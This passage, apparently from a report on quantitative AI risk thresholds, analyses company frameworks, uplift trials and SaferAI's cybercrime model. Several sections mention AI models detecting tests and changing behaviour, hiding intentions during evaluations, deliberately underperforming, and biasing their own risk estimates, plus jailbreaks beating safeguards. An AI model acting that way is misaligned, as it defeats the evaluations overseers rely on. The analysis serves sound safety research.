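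Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI argued that a tendency to deceive may make loss of control more likely, which is plausible but does not justify the limit. A weak model might lie constantly without being able to escape human control. A very capable model might score well because it detected the test and changed its behaviour, a possibility xAI itself warned about.

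The limit on restricted queries was closer to the danger it was meant to control. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to write a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. But an attacker can ask more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would succeed with probability

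1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Assuming that steps are independent can also make the same limit look much too reassuring. xAI identified five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon and wanted to block help at each. If an attacker needed help with all five and had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting it each time, the chance of getting through would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. But a single jailbreak, a trick for getting round the safeguards, might work at every step. If 1 in 20 attackers had such a jailbreak, 1 in 20 would get through. xAI did not publish either calculation, and its limit is compatible with both.

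xAI (2025) kept both limits in December, when it replaced the document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It did change the size of harm that it focused on, from more than 100 deaths to the figure in a new Californian law, which counts the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Neither limit appears in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, compare the results with "risk tiers", add a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. It does not publish the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It no longer names the benchmarks it uses, and it makes the final decision by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

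The new procedure is more sensible than relying on a MASK score because it covers more kinds of risk and takes account of how reliable the tests are. But in November 2025 any reader could compare Grok 4.1's score of 0.49 with the limit of 0.50, notice how close they were, and argue that the limit was too lax. Nobody outside xAI can make the same comparison for a model released under the June framework, because xAI removed the badly chosen numerical limit without giving the public another standard to hold it to.

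### How wide the measurements are

For biological weapons, the most relevant measurement is uplift. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic thought this was close enough to its threshold that it could not rule out needing stronger safeguards, so it applied them.

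A ratio like this is very sensitive to errors in the smaller number. If each average could be wrong by 10 percentage points, the true ratio could be anything from 1.5 (53/35) to 4.9 (73/15). A threefold limit, for example, would fall in the middle of that range. Anthropic's decision to act because it could not rule out the danger was reasonable, since it did not depend on the ratio being exactly 2.5.

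Writing a good plan is also different from carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

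The models may still have helped. Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A standard calculation gives a ratio of 0.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with the models making success almost three times as likely. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show whether they gave a smaller uplift, and models have improved a great deal since then.

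Measurements of general ability also have wide uncertainty ranges. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom. METR explained that the range was wide because the model could do nearly all of the test tasks, which left little evidence about longer ones.

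A company that had set a limit of, say, 24 hours could therefore have said that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably below it, but not with much confidence. This problem will tend to recur with each new generation of models, because existing tests are always too easy for the most capable ones.

### What happened when models reached a threshold

A threshold can affect a company's behaviour without containing a number, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI does not define "many". On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level.

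Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown that the company attributed to Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

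OpenAI acted before it was sure, as a cautious company should when faced with epistemic uncertainty. If it had waited for its best estimate to cross the threshold, it would have continued for more than three weeks with a model that turned out to be over it. But the framework's wording also left OpenAI a lot of freedom. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, yet some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. Whether that complied with the rule depends on when the new safeguards became adequate, which OpenAI itself decided.

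Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On 9 November it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the current threshold, which concerns doubling the pace of AI progress, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

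As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Anthropic's policy allows it to act on a rate of progress that it observes or expects, so it can respond before it has measurements. But outsiders can't check an expectation against a test result. The main procedural consequence is also fairly mild. If Anthropic publishes a risk report on such a model with important parts removed, it must let at least one outside reviewer see a fuller version and comment publicly.

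On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The company did not need a numerical limit to make this judgement about two trends.

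### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers, estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, and decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, before going ahead. They may define the tiers by capabilities and express their estimates in words or numbers. xAI's June 2026 framework follows the Code closely but publishes no probabilities.

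California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. xAI quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful supervision, or a model evading control.

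The law sets the size of the harm but gives no probability for "foreseeable and material". One company could read the phrase as a chance of one in 100 and another as one in 100,000. Leaving the probability unspecified may be sensible. Legislators are entitled to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, because that is a question of values, and anyone can count the victims after an accident. But nobody could yet verify that a company had kept the chance of such an accident below one in 100,000.

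Companies can still use their own definitions for their own decisions. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and the company deals with California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. An accident that seriously injured 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

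### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of number. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, he wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development, with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next at position i, then over N fragments

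perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always assigned the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from tests on private code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose only from about 37 to 47 per cent. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

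*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea of limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Perplexity has advantages for setting such limits because a company can measure it cheaply and exactly, on as much text as it likes, without estimating the number of terrorists. The uncertainty lies in deciding what a given perplexity implies about danger.

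The Rupture Brief summarises two objections that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in a reply on 4 December. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. Loss also fell by just 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open problems, so if one company's code were easier to predict and this lowered its loss by 0.05, the difference would equal more than a fifth of that improvement.

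Kaplan also objects that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and leaves out what later training adds. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 had more of the later training. If companies agreed to cap only pretraining, Kaplan expects them to expand reinforcement learning instead, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

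The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 is strong evidence that perplexity can't serve as the only limit, though the index belongs to Anthropic and outsiders can't check it. A limit on perplexity could still be useful, even if it doesn't cover every risk. The lack of a common test is easier to fix, since an independent body could keep a secret set of texts and measure every company's models on it. Without a common test, a company near the limit could choose a more favourable one, much as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office got back under its limit by changing its VaR model. The two OpenAI essays did not propose outside checks, while Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the companies.

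### Should developers state a probability?

Koessler and colleagues want developers to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A company would decide what probability of disaster it could accept, estimate roughly what level of model capability would produce that probability, and test its models for that capability.

A simple calculation illustrates both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose that n people a year try to make a biological weapon, that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI, and that a model multiplies this chance by U. For small probabilities, the model adds a yearly risk of about

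n × (U − 1) / 100,000

If the company accepts an added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, U can be no higher than 1 + 10/n, where U is the factor by which the model multiplies people's chances of success and n is the number of people trying. The limit on U is 11 for one person, 2 for ten people and 1.1 for 100. Nobody knows n to within a factor of ten, so a company that published "uplift must stay below 2.0" on this basis would be claiming far more precision than it has.

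The calculation is still useful because it shows that the number of people trying matters as much as the uplift. Without it, a company might spend all its effort measuring the uplift more exactly. Researchers have built much fuller models of this kind, including one for cybercrime.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, has questioned whether risk thresholds are practical at present. Its members have an interest in avoiding limits that outsiders could hold them to. But the wide uncertainty in the uplift trials' results supports its position, and so does OpenAI's experience with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those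 for aviation or nuclear power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that AI safety frameworks imply an unreasonable degree of confidence even when they contain no numbers. A rule that a company will add certain safeguards once a model has a certain ability makes sense only if the company can detect the ability in time and the safeguards will work. Someone who doubts either condition will not be reassured by the rule's lack of false precision.

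Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good test of this criticism. Anthropic had described such reports as a way to "quantify risk", but it states the main conclusions in words. For example, it concludes that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model's behaviour without anyone having noticed. Anthropic gives four separate arguments for this, rating the danger "unlikely" based on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

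Whether four moderate arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the danger starts at even odds, and each argument alone would reduce its probability to 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. Four independent arguments would reduce the odds to one to 4⁴, or one to 256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. But if all four fail when a model can hide its intentions during tests, the probability might stay close to 20 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, listing as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", the completeness assumption that troubled reviewers of reactor studies.

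MIRI is right that a risk claim can still be confident without numbers. That doesn't justify leaving them out, because people interpret "very unlikely" differently, as they do other verbal labels. If Anthropic published a range, even one as wide as 0.1 to 10 per cent, critics could ask which assumptions produced the lower end and whether anyone should accept a risk at the upper end.

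## A probabilistic model of AI-assisted cybercrime

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a method for estimating how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks. The method works like the probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, with an attack in place of an accident. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of attack and estimated that the best AI of the time increased the expected harm from seven. They also advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and a language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) generated those for the other eight.

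### Four factors multiplied together

In the method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe, the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is

annual harm = N × A × P × D

Here N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage from a success. An attack has several steps, all of which must succeed, so

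P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the step before.

The table works through an attack with three steps. Its numbers are invented, as are those in the later calculations that begin with "suppose".

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 50%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 50%, 60% |
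| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 10% | 18% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Annual harm | $40 million | $162 million |

The harm roughly quadruples, even though no single factor doubles, because the increases multiply: 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.25 = 4.05. A model that included only the chance of success would have shown less than half of the change.

Nobody knows these factors exactly, so experts give a range for each one. A computer then draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible totals instead of a single figure.

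The width of that distribution depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that each of the four factors with AI is within a factor of two of the figure in the table. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the total is uncertain by a factor of 2^√4, or four, either way. The 90 per cent range then runs from about $40 million, which would mean no increase, to about $650 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 2⁴, or 16, and the range runs from about $10 million to $2.6 billion.

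SaferAI's simulation partly addresses this problem by taking all the factors from one expert at a time. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces a pessimistic total, which averaging across experts would hide. But the simulation does not separately link an expert's error on the number of attackers to the same expert's error on damage.

### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

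SaferAI classified attacks by attacker, target and method, then narrowed the 560 possible combinations to nine scenarios. These range from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the team first used crime statistics, incident reports and a specialist's review to estimate the harm if attackers got no useful help from AI.

Murray and colleagues tested this kind of review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the chance of success at one step from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer suggested about 60. This is evidence that a specialist looking for large errors can find them. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the genuine estimates, which came with a warning for all three steps that the source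 material was weak.

SaferAI then linked the factors to AI using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws. For each factor, experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimated how likely attackers would be to complete a given step with access to an AI model if that task was the hardest the model could reliably solve. Anyone can then use a new model's test results to look up an estimate of harm.

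This is efficient, but it depends on the tests measuring the right ability. Hacking puzzles are a poor measure of how well an AI can deceive people, and SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for that. The estimates also stop at the hardest task, so the risk model can't distinguish AI that solves every task in both benchmarks from AI that is far more capable.

SaferAI used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. It approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. They assessed a scenario in which criminals lock up a small company's data and demand a ransom. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert could have to give 50 estimates,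 each with a range and an explanation. One scenario could take up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI tried using a language model for the other scenarios.

### The results

Murray and colleagues ran their final simulations in October 2025, when the best AI systems could solve 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. SaferAI calls any increase in expected harm "uplift", which is broader than an increase in one person's chance of success. Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift. The largest relative increase in expected harm was in the scenario where amateurs send deceptive emails, to which the hacking benchmarks were least relevant. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

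In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransom attacks on large companies, expected harm fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead the attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the fall also came partly from the shape of the estimates. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

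For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI fitted a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 100 attackers, with limits of 50 and 400, giving an average of 142. If the language model's best guess with AI is 120, with limits of 90 and 150, the average is 120. The best guess rises by a fifth, but the average falls by 15 per cent. An apparent reduction in harm may therefore come partly from false precision in the language model's answers.

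Human and machine estimates can be compared directly only for the ransom attacks on small companies. The language model's probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the experts', but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these gaps. If the language model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 54 per cent too low, its total will be 0.46³, or about a tenth, of the correct one. The experts' actual estimates of added risk were much higher than the language model's, in places more than ten times as high.

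This doesn't mean the experts were right. The average of their distribution was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals, so a minority of very high values raised it substantially. Suppose eight experts think AI doubles the harm, and a ninth thinks AI multiplies it by 100. The average is a 13-fold increase, which none of them believes.

The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, since the others may know something that expert doesn't. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

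Murray and colleagues think the results are still useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first. This is reasonable if the errors are similar across scenarios. But if the language model underestimates one kind of attack by a factor of ten and another by a factor of two, it may rank them in the wrong order.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The five characters agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too similar, which would make their agreement weak evidence. Suppose five estimates are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

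5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent estimates.

The language model's estimates were also less uncertain overall than the human experts', especially for more capable AI. The experts' distributions had longer tails when the hypothetical AI was more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems in use. The language model's distributions did not follow this pattern. It sometimes estimated less harm from AI that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had told it that this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

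The prompt that SaferAI published with its method may have encouraged exact-looking answers. It included instructions not to "just use round increments" and to avoid words like "roughly", on the grounds that such words make good estimates less likely when the true value is near the end of a range. It also included a request for a range and a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past. Even so, a language model may answer 37 per cent instead of "about 40" only because of its instructions, without the reason for the extra digit that a person would usually have.

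Using language models to estimate probabilities is easier to justify than using them to estimate quantities. They are cheap, their probability estimates were close to the experts', and a human specialist checked all their estimates of AI's effects for implausible values. However, the close agreement is less impressive because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If a step already succeeds 80 per cent of the time without AI, there is little room to disagree about how much AI will help.

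In earlier tests, Murray and colleagues found that the language model's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, and that its answers were similar whichever of the two benchmarks they used. These tests measured consistency rather than accuracy, because neither the second group of experts nor the real effect of AI on crime was available as an agreed standard.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. It warns of circularity in using language models to estimate the dangers of language models. A more capable model might recognise what its answers are for and bias them. There is no evidence that this happened in SaferAI's study, but the possibility is a reason to keep checking the estimates against human judgement as models improve.

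### Steps that succeed together

SaferAI asks experts for the chance of completing each step of an attack given success at the previous one, so it does not simply treat the steps as independent. However, the experts may not adjust their answers enough to account for that earlier success.

Suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete any step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half complete any step 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate at a single step is 50 per cent. Someone who multiplies this average for a three-step attack gets 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The correct figure is

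(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365

or 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as high. With ten steps, multiplying the averages gives about 0.1 per cent, when the correct figure is about 17 per cent.

An expert who understood the question perfectly would give 50 per cent for the first step, 82 per cent for the second and 89 per cent for the third. The later figures are higher because most attackers who get that far are skilled. Multiplying them gives the correct 36.5 per cent. But to give these figures, the expert would have to work out in their head how each success changes the mix of remaining attackers, which is difficult.

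Skill is a shared cause of success across the steps of an attack, as the economy was of default across borrowers in the Gaussian copula. AI could be another, since a model that helps with one step will often help with the next. SaferAI partly allows for this by asking experts to assume a particular level of AI ability. It could also have added skill to the risk model as a separate variable, but left it out for simplicity.

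The four main factors can also rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues give the example that more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, which their model does not capture. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 50 per cent above or 50 per cent below its average, and they all move together. The expected harm is then

(1.5⁴ + 0.5⁴) / 2 ≈ 2.6

times the product of the averages. Dependence can also reduce harm, for example if more attackers compete for the same victims and each gets less money.

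In their paper on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume that their factors are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". This is partly self-criticism, because several contributors work at SaferAI, including Malcolm Murray, who led the cybercrime study. Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers keep making the assumption because estimating every correlation can add more uncertainty than it removes. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 possible correlations between pairs, so five factors have 10 and ten factors have 45.

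### What the model leaves out

SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about average values, not the full spread of outcomes. This approach probably understates total damage when a few attacks cause most of it. In the invented example, 200 successful attacks a year cause $40 million of damage without AI. Suppose one success in 1,000 causes $1 billion of damage instead of the usual $200,000. Such an attack would happen about once every five years and add $200 million to the average annual damage, making the total six times as large. There is a 37 per cent chance that five years of records would contain no such attack, so an expert who relied on those records could easily miss most of the risk. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately.

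The choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have already happened. SaferAI defends this for forecasts of the next 12 months, since new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. The defence is weaker over longer periods, especially if AI allows attacks that nobody could carry out before. Those attacks have a baseline of zero, so analysts cannot express AI's effect as a multiple of existing harm. As in the Reactor Safety Study, the total also leaves out any route that the analysts have not thought of.

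Other simplifications make the estimates too high. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. SaferAI thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but that does not mean defenders will not adopt it at all.

The workshop concluded that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Such a model may be good enough to compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. Omitting scenarios does lower the total, but the total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. SaferAI's estimates might be too high because of its assumptions about access and defence.

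A mistake in measuring AI ability would affect every scenario. If testers fail to get the best performance out of an AI model, or the model deliberately does badly, all the estimates of harm will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this danger, if estimated explicitly, would outweigh any other factor in a large set of risk models.

Adding detail does not necessarily help. Breaking an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to match to a test, and may show where a defence would work best, but small errors multiply across the steps. If an expert overestimates each probability by 10 per cent, the overall estimate is 1.33 times the correct value with three steps and 2.6 times with ten. Many participants at the workshop doubted that the available data justified more complicated models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail can create "a false sense of accuracy". SaferAI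 had reached a similar view of its own method, and combined some steps because experts could judge the overall result better than the separate parts.

### A network for setting thresholds

Some of the workshop paper's contributors had earlier proposed a model that could include more dependence between variables and more of what defenders do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether AI has made the risk of cyberattacks intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. SaferAI's model is a simple Bayesian network that follows one attack from start to finish. The proposed network would represent the wider contest between attackers and defenders, with a final variable for the level of risk, from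 "low" to "intolerable".

The main attraction is that new evidence changes all the connected probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI has made a kind of attack much easier. If it has, a sudden rise in attacks has a 60 per cent chance of happening this year, and if it hasn't, a 15 per cent chance. After such a rise, the probability that AI has made the attack much easier is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

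or 50 per cent. The network would then raise its estimates for everything that depends on that variable, including other attacks that use the same AI.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with deceptive emails. Their network links the quality of AI-written messages and the strength of email filters, among other things, to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The network is illustrative and does not estimate the actual risk. They acknowledge that the data may be too poor to fill a large network. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly as factors are added. A variable that depends on four yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 16 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't represent loops, such as attackers responding to a new defence and defenders responding in turn.

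They argue that using distributions instead of single estimates will "prevent the false precision and overconfidence" that single estimates often involve. This is too optimistic, because people can still understate their uncertainty when they give a distribution. The Reactor Safety Study gave error ranges that its reviewers considered far too narrow, and SaferAI's language model gave narrower ranges than the human experts did.

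Building a network also doesn't settle how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a question for society, not statistics. SaferAI has produced estimates, but only by leaving out much of the dependence and nearly all of the defence. The Berkeley network can represent both, but nobody has yet supplied enough evidence to use it.

### Could the predictions fail a test?

SaferAI's estimates can't be backtested because there is no set of outcomes to compare them with. The workshop participants saw this as a dilemma, since the disasters that would validate a model of catastrophic risk are the ones it is supposed to help prevent. Validation is more promising for ordinary cybercrime because it happens all the time. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures show no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model.

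For this test to work, attackers must be using AI as much as the model assumes. Suppose AI makes an attack ten times as harmful, but accounts for only a tenth of the attacks that would have happened anyway. Total harm from that kind of attack then rises to

0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

times its old level, not ten times. If this kind of attack also makes up only 5 per cent of recorded cybercrime losses, and other losses stay the same, the overall figure rises by 4.5 per cent. Nobody would notice such a change in statistics that vary widely from year to year.

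The modellers would therefore have to state in advance which attacks they mean, how capable the AI is, how many attackers use it and when the effect should appear. Those attacks would have to be counted in the same way before and after attackers adopt the AI, with an allowance for improvements in defence. The predicted range would also have to exclude "no change", or finding no change would still fit the prediction. For damage with a long tail, it would be better to predict a typical year as well as the average, because a few rare disasters could raise the average tenfold without affecting most years.

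Even a tenfold rise would not prove the model right, since crime can increase for other reasons. Murray and colleagues recognise that AI ability and crime figures are both changing quickly, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They propose publishing predictions before controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI. One of their models also predicts a substantial increase in the number of ransom attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies could check this prediction, and it is a better test than total damage because it concerns one factor and does not depend on a few very expensive attacks.

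### The case for publishing the numbers

SaferAI's main reply to its critics is that specific numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Two experts might both think AI will make an attack six times as harmful, one because they expect six times as many attempts and the other because they expect each success to do six times the damage. They would recommend different defences, but might never discover their disagreement if both had written only "significant uplift".

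The study provides some evidence for this argument. Murray and colleagues compared the factors separately and found that the language model and the human experts mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities. Researchers therefore know to examine the quantities next, whichever side is right. This benefit depends on readers examining the factors, though. Someone who sees only that harm rose in seven of nine scenarios will not learn that a language model supplied most of the estimates, or that the two decreases may partly reflect the width of its ranges.

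SaferAI also points out that rigorous safety methods took decades to develop in nuclear power and aviation, and presents its work as a first step in the same direction. The workshop paper names the Reactor Safety Study as a particular inspiration. That study's history supports using an imperfect model to look for weak points, but it also shows what can go wrong when officials publicise the total. SaferAI has tried to prevent this by warning readers about its own figures.

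The comparison with reactors has limits. As Jackson and colleagues note, engineers can usually list and describe the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in much more open-ended conditions. Unlike reactor components, attackers also change their methods in response to defences. But cyberattacks are far more common than reactor meltdowns, so if companies and governments kept better records, modellers could discover some of their mistakes within a few years rather than decades.

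Other researchers want to extend the method to biological weapons, where it loses that advantage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes multiplying the probabilities of successive stages in the same way, with experts estimating how much AI helps at each one. It acknowledges that there is no database of biological attacks like those for cybersecurity, so experts would have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It therefore recommends training them to judge their own uncertainty, and including specialists in weapons and defence as well as people who understand the AI tests. These precautions are sensible, but nobody could check the resulting probabilities against a record of real attacks.

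## Practices that limit overconfidence in risk estimates

Nobody can backtest the probability of a kind of attack that has never happened, so anyone who relies on such an estimate needs another safeguard against overconfidence. Banks and their regulators have tried several since 2008, and engineers, psychologists and medical researchers have tested others. The evidence for these safeguards ranges from controlled studies to little more than a plausible argument, and most of them address only one or two sources of error.

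### Independent challenge

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks were to review each model at least once a year. The guidance emphasized checks in good economic times, when loss estimates tend to become too optimistic.

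Independent challenge can catch bad data, faulty arithmetic and misuse. SaferAI's reviewer spotted all three falsified probabilities in the cybercrime model. But challenge failed at JPMorgan less than a year after the guidance appeared, when reviewers approved the new VaR model even though the bank had not fixed the spreadsheet problem they had found. Cases like these can't show how often challenge works, because the press rarely reports on models that reviewers correct.

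In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that keeps effective challenge but drops the annual minimum for model reviews. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank simply for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

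The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has given bank examiners a separate framework for these. The OCC (2026) suggests more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may therefore need closer checks than a sophisticated one that drafts internal documents.

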